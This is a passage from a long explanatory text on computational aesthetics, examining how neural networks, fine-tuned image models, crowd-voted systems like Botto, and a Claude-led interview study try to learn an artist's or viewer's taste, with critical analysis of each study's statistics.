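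McCormack and Lomas first checked whether a simple measurement could replace Lomas's own ratings. They calculated seven properties of every picture and compared each with his scores. Algorithmic complexity, roughly how much data remains after a computer compresses the picture, matched best, with a correlation of 0.76. A second measure of complexity, based on fine visual detail, reached 0.68. Fractal dimension, which earlier research had linked to beauty, reached only 0.28, probably because the forms don't repeat at different scales. At least with these forms, Lomas tended to score complex pictures higher, contrary to Birkhoff's formula, which divides order by complexity.

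A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation in the scores, which is a lot for a single number, but the measures missed distinctions that mattered to Lomas. One measure counts the separate regions in a picture and subtracts the holes. High values identified the "worms" well, but the lowest values included both failed growths and a few forms that he had rated highly.

They then used ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on 1.2 million pictures to recognise objects. It converts a picture into 2,048 numbers that describe its visual features. Even before further training, forms with high scores tended to lie near one another on a map of these numbers. McCormack and Lomas replaced the network's last layers and trained the new ones on 1,421 of the forms, once to predict the category and once to predict the score. They tested both versions on the other 353.

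The retrained network chose Lomas's category 87.0% of the time. Its scores had a root mean square error of 0.716. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so a few large errors can outweigh many small ones. Errors of 0, 0, 1 and 1 on four forms would give 0.71.

The network's confidence also predicted its mistakes fairly well. McCormack and Lomas ranked the test pictures by the gap between the network's scores for its top two categories. The network was right more than 97% of the time in the top half, where the gaps were widest, and 67.6% of the time in the bottom quarter. An artist could accept the confident answers and check only the doubtful pictures, which were mostly ones that a person would also find hard to categorize.

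Predictions from the twelve parameters alone were much worse, with 68.3% of categories correct and a root mean square error of 1.88 for the scores. The growth process explains much of this, because a tiny change in one parameter at a critical point can produce a completely different form. Forms that Lomas loved and forms he rejected often had similar parameters.

Cohen had met this obstacle in 2006, when he wanted a critic for AARON's pictures and thought he would first have to invent a way of describing them. Lomas instead used a network that other people had trained on ordinary objects. It described abstract forms well enough to track his judgments of them, which supports Paul Cohen's view that this part of his father's problem no longer exists.

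The weaker prediction is still useful because the program can make it before spending time growing and rendering a form. Lomas's earlier software had guessed from the most similar parameter settings and got 49.8% of the categories right. (The paper reports that method's error on the scores as a "mean square error" of 2.78, which can't be compared directly with the different measure used for the new network.) He added charts to the software that show where in parameter space the predicted category changes. In his experience, the richest forms often appear where one kind of growth is turning into another. The model may be least reliable there, because forms between two kinds are likely to be hard for it to categorize.

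### How much the network had learned

Lomas never had to explain his scores, and the network still came close to them on pictures it had not trained on. This is the best evidence so far that an artist can pass on some taste just by judging, though it is harder to tell how much Lomas passed on.

The 87.0% mostly measures how well the network sorted forms by type, since a label such as "brain" describes a form without rating it. The exceptions are "mess" and "no growth", which Lomas counted as failures and the network often confused with each other. The figure is impressive for sorting, because always answering "mess" would have been right for only about 30% of the pictures. When Lomas sorted 100 of the pictures again without seeing his old labels, he gave 97% of them the same label, so the network had perhaps ten points left to gain.

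He did not repeat the ratings in this way. An error of 0.716 is about as small as anyone could hope for if he would give the same form a 6 one week and a 7 the next, but if he would always give it a 6, the network still had more to learn about his ratings. The paper also gives no error for a simple guess, such as always predicting the average score, so there is no baseline for comparison.

The 251 empty pictures, where the growth had failed, make the task easier because they all have a score of 0 and are easy to recognise. If the test set had a proportional share of them and the network got every one right, its error on the remaining pictures would have been about 0.77, so they don't explain the network's success. They could explain much more of the 0.76 for complexity. If the real forms had an average score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a program that reported only whether a picture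 was empty would have a correlation of nearly 0.7 with Lomas's scores. A 0 could also mean that he had never rated the form, in which case a network trained on it would be learning about gaps in his records.

Because Lomas bred new forms from old favourites, many test pictures probably had close relatives among the training pictures. That suits McCormack and Lomas's aim of helping an artist search a system he is already exploring. They wanted the network to filter and suggest, and left the final judgment to him. But a network that had learned only to prefer intricate, folded surfaces might do well on these forms and be useless for his next series. The study doesn't show the network judging a new series or another artist's work. McCormack and Lomas said their next step was to work with other artists, and they published their data hoping others would do the same.

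### Learning from fewer choices

Few painters have 1,774 rated pictures. To learn a person's taste from fewer ratings, researchers usually start with a model of what many people like, then fit only how that person differs. Several groups tried this in 2026, when image models were much better than in 2020.

A program can save a painter effort by asking her to rate only the pictures that reveal most about her taste. If everyone likes a picture, learning that she likes it too reveals little. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) describes a system that looks for pictures on which the public disagrees and on which the particular user departs from the public. It then adds what it has learned from other people with similar tastes, which helps most when such people exist.

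Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, used the past choices of 631 people who had picked between pairs of AI-generated images. They compressed 512 visual attributes, such as styles, moods and colour palettes, into 50 dimensions shared by everyone, and represented each person's taste as 50 weights, one for each dimension. The model multiplies an image's score on each dimension by the person's weight, adds up the results, and puts the difference between two images' totals into the Bradley–Terry formula.

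With just two dimensions, say muted colour and human figures, a painter might have weights of 1.5 and −0.5. If one picture scores 0.8 and 0.2 on these dimensions, its total is 1.1. If another scores 0.3 and 0.9, its total is 0. The formula gives a 75% chance that she picks the first. Each choice adjusts the weights slightly, and because the full model has only 50 weights, a few dozen choices can be enough to begin predicting her taste. To avoid overfitting to so few choices, the model starts from weights that fit the whole group and penalises large departures from them.

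Bai and colleagues tested the model on 50 pairs from each person that they had not used to fit it. Personal weights predicted about 77% of the choices, compared with about 69.5% for one shared set of weights. Random guessing would get 50%, so a gain of more than seven points is substantial. Some of the gain may come from people returning to the same subjects, because the test and training pairs came from the same histories. Bai and colleagues also used the fitted weights to guide an image generator, but a language model, not the users, judged the results, so that part of the study is weaker evidence about anyone's taste.

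A study of portrait retouching found almost no gain of this kind. In *PALATE*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 portraits, each with three versions by professional retouchers, and had 25 volunteers rank the versions under five set aesthetic styles. Their system, also called PALATE, does no retouching and only chooses among the finished versions. It adds together a score shared by all users, a score for the style, and a small correction for the individual, which is stored as 128 numbers. During training, the system repeatedly uses what it has learned about individuals to update the style scores, then uses those to update the shared score, so that a new user starts from a better general model.

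Wang and colleagues tested it on six volunteers and 200 portraits kept out of training. They compared it with existing models, the best of which was PickScore, a general model that predicts which images people prefer.

| What the prediction used | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 58.06% |
| PALATE's shared score alone | 71.83% |
| Shared score plus the wrong style | 69.92% |
| Shared score plus the right style | 72.83% |
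| The same, plus 50 rankings from the new user | 72.94% |

More than nine tenths of the improvement over PickScore comes from the shared score, which reflects how these volunteers generally judged retouched portraits. Knowing the style adds one percentage point. Fifty rankings from the individual add 0.11 percentage points, or about four more correct answers in 3,600 pairs. A less cautious way of fitting the individual correction lowered accuracy to 71.85% because it fitted chance patterns in the 50 rankings.

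The style may not be a matter of personal taste either. The volunteers produced 25,000 rankings, or one per person for each portrait, so each of them apparently judged under a single style. If so, the system may have learned partly how people apply an instruction. It works as a tool for choosing retouched portraits, but it is poor evidence that a program can learn an individual's taste from a few choices.

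The contrast with Bai and colleagues probably arises because generated images give people more to disagree about. Generated images can differ in almost everything, while three professional versions of one portrait differ in skin tone, smoothing and colour. PALATE also describes each retouched version with only 195 measurements, which may leave out whatever the volunteers disagreed on. Six test users are too few to establish the cause.

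Both systems have a limit that matters more for an artist than for an ordinary user. The model of Bai and colleagues describes everyone's taste with the same 50 dimensions. A person's weights can reverse the usual preference on a dimension, as the tastes of many people in Higashi's study would require, but they can't add a new dimension. A painter who cares about something that none of the dimensions measures would appear to have weak or erratic preferences. Lomas's network could adapt more freely to his taste because only his ratings shaped its final layers, but it needed more than a thousand of them.

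### Botto and its voters

Judgments can also come from a crowd instead of one person. *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993) let visitors to an exhibit direct the evolution of pictures together. According to *Art and Electronic Media*, a supercomputer showed 16 images on an arc of screens, and visitors stood on sensors in front of the ones they liked. Those images survived and produced the next generation. The computer used the visitors' choices but did not learn to predict them.

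Botto, an art system designed by the German artist Mario Klingemann, learns to predict what its public will prefer. It has run since October 2021. Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein (2022) describe its weekly cycle in *Botto*. A program combines random words and sentences into prompts, and image models turn these into thousands of pictures. An evaluator called the taste model selects 350 of them. Members of the public then see two pictures at a time and choose one. The overall winner goes to auction, and the votes train both the taste model and the program that writes the prompts. By late 2022, more than 5,000 people had taken part and Botto had sold 42 works for about $2.5 million.

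Originally, only investors could vote. Fortune (2023) reported that members had to buy at least one of the project's crypto tokens, then worth about 17 cents, and Klingemann and colleagues explain that people with more tokens could cast stronger votes. At first, the project also used its auction income to buy back tokens, which raised the value of voters' holdings and gave them a reason to choose pictures that would sell. The community has since changed how it distributes rewards, and by 2025 any visitor to the website could vote, according to Fortune (2025). Klingemann admitted to the magazine that voters might be torn between choosing what they like and what they expect to sell.

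The taste model learns to predict votes, and it can't distinguish a vote for a picture the voter loves from a vote for one she finds dull but saleable. According to Botto's documentation, 500 votes from separate people influence the training more than 2,000 votes from one person, and the training ignores auction prices. This limits the power of rich voters, but voters still have a motive to guess what buyers want or what other voters will choose.

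Even if everyone voted sincerely, the pooled result might not match any voter's taste. People who dislike what Botto makes also have little reason to stay. Over time, its work may come to match the voters' taste as much because those people left as because Botto learned from the votes.

The taste model learns from the voters, but it also controls which images they see. Botto now makes up to 70,000 images a week, of which 350, or about half of one per cent, reach the voters. If the model wrongly rejects a kind of picture, voters can't correct the mistake because they never see it. Lomas's method has a milder form of this problem, since his early scores influenced which forms he later saw. Klingemann counters the problem in Botto by including some pictures that look unlike anything the voters have seen. In *Botto DAO One Year Anniversary Event* (2022), he said he hoped this would keep Botto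 from becoming repetitive or "just trying to please".

Even so, there are signs that Botto's art became less varied. Estorick (2026), an essay in a book published by Botto's own organisation, finds that the range of colours shrank and human figures became rarer over the first year's 52 works. Voters picked those works, so the change could come from their preferences, the taste model's selection, or both. New image models might also have contributed. Estorick sees a conflict between the project's democratic aims and a system in which people can buy voting power.

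In July 2025 Botto gained an evaluator that also applies written criteria. Botto's *Creative Reasoning* describes a process in which language models set an aim for each session, generate a picture, criticise it and try again. The criteria include composition and lighting, but also "Populist Appeal" and "Meme Potential", so the program aims at popularity before anyone votes. It also compares each picture with earlier ones and the votes they received. At first, this slower process produced one sixth of the pictures put to the vote.

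Klingemann designed Botto and is the only person who works on its AI code. He still adjusts how the votes affect the training so that Botto learns as well as possible, which means that one artist decides what counts as learning well. But the project forbids anyone, including him, to edit the images or write the prompts.

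## Taste learned from an artist's finished works

Few painters have rated their pictures as Lomas did, but most have finished works, often hundreds, and a model can train on those without further effort from the painter. Painters presumably let a canvas leave the studio only if they judge it good enough, so their finished works should contain a good deal of evidence about their taste.

The American painter David Salle has been testing this idea since about 2022, mostly with the engineer Grant Davis. Salle became known in New York in the early 1980s for canvases that combine images from unrelated sources. He also writes art criticism, so he is better than most painters at saying what a picture lacks.

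### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of examples. Davis and Salle used Stable Diffusion, a public image model that had already learned from a vast number of internet pictures. It had learned by removing noise from them, and fine-tuning repeats the exercise with one artist's works:

1. The training program takes a painting from the set and adds random noise to it.
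2. The model estimates the noise.
3. The program compares this estimate with the noise it added, then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error.
4. It repeats these steps many times, with different paintings and different amounts of noise.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some at each step until an image remains.

Suppose one spot in a painting has a brightness of 0.6 and the program adds 0.3, for a total of 0.9. If the model estimates the noise at 0.1, it has in effect guessed that the spot was 0.8, perhaps because similar spots in internet pictures usually are. Correcting the error of 0.2 moves its later estimates towards the painter's darker tone. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, but the principle is the same.)

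Adjusting a whole model takes a lot of computing power, so many people train only a small correction to it, using a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the correction might be the product of a 1,000 by 4 table and a 4 by 1,000 table, so the training learns 8,000 numbers instead of a million. In an example from a wiki at Aarhus University, a user can add a LoRA trained on pictures of mezzanines to a general model, then request a picture of a student apartment with a mezzanine.

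Neither method has anyone judge a picture. The model learns from the painter's weakest canvas in the same way as from his best, and it learns nothing from a canvas he destroyed. Wand Technologies, the company behind an app that Davis created, asks users who want a personal model only for images that "represent a style".

### Sending the machine to art school

Salle first tried a general model with no fine-tuning. He typed "a painting by David Salle" and got a funny portrait that looked partly like his own work and partly like Francis Bacon's, he told Delgado (2025) in *David Salle’s brush with artificial intelligence*, an interview for the magazine Apollo.

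Davis then trained a model on hundreds of Salle's paintings, followed by dozens of photographs of details. In the New York Times article *Is It Good Enough to Fool My Gallerist?*, Small (2023) describes the sessions that followed. The team used text prompts, including lines by the poet Ben Lerner. In one session a single line produced about 50 images, and Salle criticised them as if a student had painted them. Early results included blobby landscapes and figures without brush strokes. Salle complained that one mountain looked "too airbrushed".

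Salle thought the trouble lay in the edges. In *How to Train an Artistic AI*, he explains that the boundary between two forms in a digital image is just pixels, whereas in a painting it results from a decisive gesture, and that how a painter handles edges largely defines his style. He decided to send the machine "to art school" and gave it a handful of paintings by each of several artists he admired. He told The Art Newspaper in 2025 that Edward Hopper was there to teach it how light and shadow create volume, Giorgio de Chirico to teach it extreme perspective, and Arthur Dove to teach it how to weave a picture together with black.

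By Salle's account, the real training came from dozens of his own quick paintings, which he made with a thick brush. "The De Chirico, the Hopper, we didn't really need that," he said. His paintings showed figures, household objects and things in nature, but the subjects didn't matter to him as long as each form had an edge made by a brush. In the last quarter of 2023, the model began to produce edges that looked like brushstrokes and described forms.

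### Why the sketches may have worked

A masterpiece is an example of many things at once. Moffitt (2025), in the Guardian article *David Salle*, says that Dove's work was used to teach the model line, rather than the use of black, and that Andy Warhol's was used to teach it colour. A painting by Dove can illustrate both line and black, and the training program has no way to specify which one Salle had in mind. Polanyi saw this gap in teaching by pointing. The quick paintings narrowed it, because their subjects varied while the thick brush stayed the same. Getting better at brushed edges would have reduced the model's error on nearly every quick painting, while getting better at chairs would have helped with only a few.

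Image resolution may have mattered too. Early versions of Stable Diffusion worked with images 512 pixels across. At that size, each pixel covers about 3 millimetres of a canvas 1.5 metres wide, so broad strokes remain visible but fine brushwork is lost. If Davis reduced the paintings to that size, the model could hardly have learned Hopper's edges from them, however many paintings it was trained on.

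It is therefore plausible that examples made to isolate one feature teach more than admired masterpieces do, but Salle's comparison wasn't controlled. He used only a handful of paintings by each master, and his sketches made up most of the training set, according to Artdaily's *David Salle's AI-driven paintings take center stage in London solo show*, so their number may have mattered more than their clarity. The model had also begun to improve before the breakthrough Salle describes. In the print version of the New York Times article, *Turning an Algorithm Into an Art Student* (2023), Small already noticed "crisp edges" in its pictures, though crisp edges don't necessarily look painted. A fair test would fine-tune one copy of the model on the masters' paintings and another on an equal number of sketches, then have Salle judge the results without knowing which copy produced them.

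Salle's success also depended partly on being able to put into words what was wrong with the model's pictures. He didn't have to write rules for steering a brush, as Cohen did for AARON's pen, but he had to notice that the edges were wrong and understand why to know what to paint for the model. A painter who could say only that the pictures looked dead would have had no obvious way to choose better examples.

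### Pastorals and tapestries

Once the model could produce painted edges, Salle trained it on his *Pastorals*, a series from 1999 and 2000. He had based them on an old opera backdrop of an Alpine landscape, which he broke up into interlocking shapes and painted in up to four clashing palettes. He told Delgado that he thought the machine needed something "already broken up into discrete bits".

He and Davis also stopped using text prompts. Salle moves a lever between "similar" and "dissimilar", which sets how far the output departs from the paintings in the training set. He doesn't explain the mechanism and says he doesn't much care how the machine works. A simple way to get this effect from a diffusion model is to start with an existing painting and add noise to it. The main shapes survive a little noise, so the new picture stays close to the old one, but a lot of noise leaves the model to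 fill in most of the picture itself.

Salle looks through the output and saves any image that seems to offer something to paint on. He might save 500 and print them on paper, then print perhaps ten of those on canvas to see whether they are worth responding to. He paints figures, clothes and teacups over the printed background. Some finished works show almost none of the print, while others show a good deal of it. He showed the first of these paintings in New York in 2024 and more in London in 2025.

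For the 2026 exhibitions in Los Angeles and Venice, Salle changed the training set to his *Tapestry Paintings* from around 1990. He had based these on Russian tapestries, which were themselves based on Italian paintings, according to *Painting in the Present Tense* (2026), Thaddaeus Ropac's press release for Venice. The *Tapestry Paintings* are darker than the *Pastorals*, with greys and browns of similar brightness. Salle told Right Click Save (2026) that the new pictures in Los Angeles were the "same process with very different results", more severe and compressed, with no horizon line.

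The change suggests that the model had learned the look of one series more than anything common to all of Salle's work, since the backgrounds had changed more in a year than his preferences presumably had. Some of the difference in the finished paintings probably comes from Salle himself, who said that after three years he was treating the machine more roughly.

### Whether the machine has taste

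Salle thinks "the machine has no taste", a remark used as the headline of *David Salle* (Lo, 2026), an interview for Tatler Asia. He has also called the model an amalgamator rather than an author, and told Right Click Save that painting will always be "the final arbiter" of what the machine contributes.

This accurately describes how Salle works, since the model makes images and he does all the choosing. But the model could also be used to judge pictures. A program could measure how well it removes noise from a given picture and compare the result with the original Stable Diffusion's. If fine-tuning had improved noise removal much more for one picture than for another, the first would probably be closer to the training set. The program could then rank pictures by the size of the improvement.

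That ranking would measure resemblance, which isn't what Salle wants. He told Delgado that the results became really exciting when he moved the lever towards "dissimilar", so the ranking might put the images he saves near the bottom. The training set also consists of finished paintings, while he is choosing backgrounds to paint over, and a picture that already looked complete might leave him nothing to add.

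Even if Salle wanted more pictures like his old ones, finished works would be a poor guide to what he would reject. Suppose a painter's 100 finished works include 80 with hard edges and 20 with soft ones. If she made 160 hard-edged pictures and 40 soft-edged ones and kept half of each, she has no preference between them. If she made 800 hard-edged pictures and kept a tenth, but made only 20 soft-edged ones and kept them all, she strongly prefers soft edges. The finished works are the same in both cases, so a model trained on them would produce about 80% hard edges in both. To work out how often she keeps each kind of picture, one also needs to know how many she made. Lomas's ratings supply that number because they include the failures.

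Finished works still contain some evidence of choice, because a painter also selects while painting. Salle defines style as the sum of all the decisions within a work, combined with talent. If none of his canvases contains a certain kind of mark, a model trained on them will rarely make it, so the model will have learned some of his judgment. But it can't distinguish a mark he tried and painted out from one that never occurred to him and that he might like.

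In 2023, Salle supplied some of the missing information. Small reports that he picked the best images from each batch to teach the model what a "correct" image would be. If Davis used these for further training, they would provide more information about Salle's taste than an equal number of old paintings, because he chose them over other images the model had produced. Suppose a model makes 80 hard-edged pictures and 20 soft-edged ones, and a painter keeps eight of the hard-edged pictures and all of the soft-edged ones. Of the 28 she kept, 71% have soft edges, so a model trained to match them would move from mostly hard edges to mostly soft ones. Small doesn't explain how Davis used the selected images, so it is hard to say how much they changed the model.

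The phrase "no taste" also leaves out the preferences that came with the general model. Developers often use automatic scores of visual appeal to choose a model's training pictures. Aperture's *How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI’s Mysterious “Black Box”?* describes an attempt to recreate the styles of particular photographers, which required undoing this scoring and "its homogenizing sheen". The same kind of scoring may have produced the airbrushed mountain that annoyed Salle. If so, the model began with a taste pooled from many people, and part of fine-tuning was removing it.

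Salle may not want a machine with his taste. According to Thaddaeus Ropac, Salle's aim was "to get outside of myself", and he likes how freely the model breaks the rules of depiction. A model that learned to reject what he rejects would remove many of the odd images before he could find a use for them.

If Salle ever wanted a critic, his studio could supply better material than his finished works. The 500 saved images and the ten printed ones are a record of his choices, provided Davis also kept the images Salle passed over. Photographs of each canvas before and after painting would show which parts of the print he left alone. They would be harder to interpret, since he may cover a good passage just to make room for a teacup.

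### Chung's drawing robots

Sougwen Chung, a Chinese-Canadian artist, has drawn with robots for more than a decade, usually in front of an audience. *MIMICRY*, Chung's page about the project, describes the first robot, from 2015, as an arm that copied the artist's gestures in real time, using an overhead camera to follow the hand. This robot did not learn from past work.

For the second robot, in 2017, Chung trained a neural network on two decades of drawings. Scanning them took two years, Chung (2023) recalls in *Where Does A.I. End and We Begin?*, a New York Times essay. Chung also wrote an algorithm to extract the lines as data, according to Dane's *Power Tool*. The network is recurrent, meaning earlier inputs affect how it handles later ones. Such a network can treat a line as a series of short movements and learn to predict the next one. If two long upward strokes in the archive usually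 lead to a curl to the left, the network will tend to continue with one.

Chung's network copied the artist's habits of mark-making. In *The Algorithmic Gesture*, an interview for the Victoria and Albert Museum, which acquired the work, Chung told Mitchell that the robot kept returning to particular ways of making marks, and that seeing them felt like meeting an artistic memory from five or six years earlier. This is good evidence that the network learned a style, although Chung was the one who recognised it and the style was already out of date. Chung also called that recognisable quality "inherent, not intentional", so the network had picked up something Chung had not put there on purpose.

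It didn't fully copy even the gestures, because a scanned drawing shows where the pen went but not how long it rested. Chung said that turning the drawings into data "flattens time" and erases the pauses, which live performance brings back. The 2015 robot could follow the hand's timing because it tracked the hand as it drew, but it had no memory of earlier drawings.

The archive may include drawings that Chung considers failures, while Salle's finished paintings would include few. Unless somebody had marked the failures, the network would learn from them as readily as from the good drawings.

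Chung decides when a performance is over, usually after about 25 minutes, and told Mitchell, "I always instinctively know when it's done." The robot has no programmed condition for stopping. No one can discard a line the robot has drawn, so Chung has to work it into the drawing, much as a musician has to respond when Lewis's Voyager plays something unexpected. A drawing may therefore succeed more because of Chung's response than because of the robot's line.

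Chung keeps adding new drawings to the dataset, and since 2017 these have come from the work with the robots. Bauman's *Sougwen Chung on Aggregated Abandon* (2026) discusses a new project that brings ten years of this joint work into the larger archive. In *RECURSIONS*, Chung says the selection contains 1,314 drawings and recordings of body signals. That number sounds like "for a lifetime" in Chinese, so quality was probably not the only reason for choosing them. A network trained on this material learns partly from marks that earlier robots made or prompted. Separating Chung's own habits from the robots' would require another network trained only on drawings from before 2015.

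## Taste drawn out by questions and explanations

David Salle could say in a sentence that he cared about edges, but he had to make dozens of quick paintings to teach this to an image model. People who want to draw taste out with questions think language models can now use such sentences.

Knowledge engineers had the same hope in the 1980s. But a skilled engineer had to spend time interviewing the expert and then turn the answers into conditions that a program could check. This was possible for a geologist's "coarse grain" but not for a painter's "lonely but not sad." A language model can question anyone for as long as they are willing to type, and it can follow up on odd answers. If it also handles images, it can estimate how well "lonely but not sad" describes a new picture, whereas an expert using a repertory grid had to rate every item herself.

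### Thirty-five questions

Yoshia Abe and two colleagues at the University of Tokyo tested this idea in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*. They recruited 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men, and had each person rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The photographs showed people, animals, scenery, buildings and plants. Earlier raters had, on average, scored a third of the photographs low, a third in the middle and a third high.

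Each participant then answered 35 typed questions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. A second copy of the model analysed the answers during the conversation and noted what was still worth asking. The questions covered the subjects and stories participants like in images, whether a picture had ever given them goosebumps, and what they tend to avoid in everyday life.

The system used the ratings and the interview notes to build a list of features, each of them a description in words:

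1. The program predicts some of the person's ratings with a weighted sum of the features it has so far, and picks out the photographs with the largest errors.
2. Claude receives those photographs, the current features and their weights, and the interview notes. It proposes up to three new features.
3. A cheaper model scores each photograph from 0 to 4 for how well each new description fits it.
4. The program drops descriptions that rarely apply or that have almost no correlation with the person's ratings, and repeats the process.
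5. After ten rounds, a final model combines the surviving features with the prediction of an image network. The network has the same basic design as the one McCormack and Lomas used, and it has trained first on many people's ratings and then on this person's.

Suppose a woman gives 4.5 to a photograph of an empty railway station, and the weighted sum predicts 3.0. She has told the interviewer that she likes places after everyone has gone home, so Claude proposes the feature "a public place with nobody in it", without anyone having to define a public place. The station scores 4 out of 4, which the program stores as 1.0. If the feature has a weight of 0.8 and nothing else changes, the prediction for the station rises to 3.8. The prediction for a half-empty café that scores 2 out of 4 rises by 0.4.

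The search for features cost about $250 in model fees for all 30 people, or roughly $8 each, far less than a knowledge engineer would have charged.

### What the interview added

Abe and colleagues set aside 45 of each person's photographs for testing. They also repeated the whole procedure without the interview notes, so Claude had to propose features from the photographs and ratings alone. The errors below are in points on the five-point scale, averaged over the 30 people.

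| What the prediction used | Interview notes | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Image network alone | No | 0.561 |
| Described features alone | Yes | 0.619 |
| Described features alone | No | 0.616 |
| Network and features | Yes | 0.549 |
| Network and features | No | 0.552 |

The full system was more accurate than the network alone for 70% of the participants, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.03). But the average improvement was only 0.012 points, on a scale that people marked in steps of 0.5.

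About three quarters of that improvement remained without the interview. Abe and colleagues conclude that the interview played a crucial role, because the advantage over the network was no longer statistically significant without it (p = 0.13). This doesn't follow, because they compared each version with the network, not with each other, and an improvement of 0.012 that passes a significance test may hardly differ from one of 0.009 that fails it. They also tried ten ways of building the final model, and the interview reduced the error in only one, which they adopted as their main system. In eight of the others the error was lower without the interview, and in one it was the same to three decimal places.

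Most of the gain therefore seems to come from Claude describing photographs the person had already rated, which doesn't require asking the person anything. The soybean program likewise got its rules from cases.

The described features predicted ratings less well than the network did, so the network was using information in the photographs that the descriptions left out. Adding the features to the network helped only when the final model let the effect of one feature depend on others. Weighted sums, which had worked well for Dawes, made the predictions slightly worse.

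This was a hard test for an interview because the system already had more than 200 of the person's ratings. A few sentences from a painter might help much more if she had rated only ten pictures, but Abe and colleagues didn't vary the number of ratings. Their questions were also about kinds of images, and the conversation took place in a text window. Showing the woman the station photograph and asking what she noticed first would be closer to the critical decision method, which takes an expert back through one real case. Newer language models may also ask better questions, though Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted people's ratings less accurately in this study than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

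When asked whether the interview had given them a clearer understanding of their own preferences, the participants answered, on average, near the top of a seven-point scale. They may have been right, but their answers are poor evidence that the interview brought out much that a program could use. Shadbolt's lighting experts were also poor judges of such methods.

The system's best result was on people's favourites, the pictures an artist would care about most. Participants gave the top mark of 5 to 59 of the 1,350 test photographs, and on these the full system's error was on average 21% lower than the network's. But these photographs were picked out by the marks people actually gave, which nobody knows in advance. A system that raises its scores for anything promising will come closer on the 5s, but it may also give high scores to many photographs the person would mark 3.5. The 21% figure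 therefore doesn't show how many of the system's top choices a painter with a thousand candidates would keep, which is what she needs to know.

### Predicting other people

Each participant also tried to predict the ratings of five others. The predictor saw all 255 of the other person's remaining ratings, with the photographs and the interview notes, and wrote a short summary of that person's taste before starting. People did worse than every program in the study. They even did worse than an average of the other 29 participants' ratings, which uses no information about the person. For 22 of the 30 participants, the full system was more accurate than the best of the five people who tried. The image network alone also beat the best person for 22 participants.

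Abe and colleagues think that people's own taste interferes with their predictions of someone else's. For each predictor, they compared the prediction error on each test photograph with the difference between the predictor's own rating and the other person's. The two tended to rise together for almost every predictor, which suggests that people guess too high when they like a photograph more than the other person does.

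That is plausible, but the calculation would produce a positive correlation even without any such bias. The error and the difference are both calculated by subtracting the other person's rating, so an unusually low rating makes both larger. For example, someone who guesses 3 for every photograph isn't influenced by their own taste. But if their own ratings are as spread out as the other person's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them, the method still gives a correlation of 0.5 between error and difference. A better test would take photographs that the other person rated the same and check whether the guesses among them follow the predictor's own ratings.

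### Predicting oneself

More than two weeks after the first session, participants rated their 45 test photographs again. The system's predictions were closer to the original ratings than these new ratings were. Abe and colleagues suggest that an AI system may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than the same person does later.

Some simple arithmetic makes the result less surprising. Suppose each rating is a stable liking plus random noise, and the noise is independent each time and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. A perfect predictor knows the stable liking exactly but can't know the noise, so its average error is

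√(2/π) × *s* ≈ 0.80*s*

A second rating by the same person contains noise of its own. The difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, so its average size is

√(2/π) × √2 × *s* ≈ 1.13*s*

The perfect predictor beats the person by a wide margin, although all it knows is what the person stably likes.

A mediocre predictor can also come closer to a person's first rating than their second rating does. With *s* at 0.5 points, the two ratings differ by 0.56 on average. If a system's errors about the stable liking have a standard deviation of 0.4, its average distance from the first rating is 0.80 × √(0.5² + 0.4²), or about 0.51. Under these assumptions, a system beats the second rating whenever its errors about the stable liking are smaller than the noise in a single rating. The result in Tokyo therefore doesn't show that the system's estimate of people's taste was more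 accurate than their own. The image network also beat the second ratings, without any interview.

The comparison favoured the programs in other ways too. They trained on ratings from the same session as the test ratings, so if someone felt generous that day, the programs could learn that generosity along with the person's taste. Participants gave their second ratings after the interview and after studying five other people's preferences, and either might have changed how they saw the photographs. It would be fairer to compare both the programs' predictions and the second ratings with each person's average over many ratings.

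### When giving reasons changes the choice

The interview itself may change people's taste. In the 1980s and 1990s, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found that people who explain their preferences often change them, and not always for the better.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students judge brands of strawberry jam that experts had already rated. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who just tasted them. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis* reports a correlation of 0.55 between the experts' ratings and those of the students who just tasted. A second study found a similar effect when 243 students chose college courses and their choices were compared with other students' evaluations.

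But there is nothing wrong with liking a jam that experts dislike. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) therefore judged choices by the person's own later satisfaction. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and chose one to take home.

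Of the women who had not given reasons, 95% chose one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had. The researchers telephoned about three and a half weeks later to ask whether the women had hung the poster, planned to keep it and still liked it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, with scores averaging 0.26 below the overall mean, compared with 0.26 above it for the others.

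Wilson and colleagues think the women wrote down whatever was easiest to say. They gave about two reasons for liking each humorous poster and only one for disliking it, although hardly anyone in the other group wanted one. It is easier to mention a caption than to explain the appeal of a Monet. The women then adopted the opinion their reasons implied, and after a few weeks at home their original preferences apparently returned.

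The attitude implied by a woman's reasons had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ratings she gave straight afterwards. A scoring formula built from those reasons would therefore have seemed almost perfect if tested the same day. But it would have described an opinion she had just formed by writing out her reasons, and it would have been much worse at predicting which poster she would enjoy a month later.

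Art training may reduce the effect of giving reasons. Women who had taken fewer art courses rated the paintings at 5.56 out of 9 on average if they had given reasons and 7.39 if they hadn't. Among those who had taken more courses, the averages were 6.50 with reasons and 6.25 without. A painter who has talked about pictures for decades may therefore be safer to interview than a student. But these groups were very small, and the difference between them was only marginally significant. Art courses also made no detectable difference to which poster the women took home.

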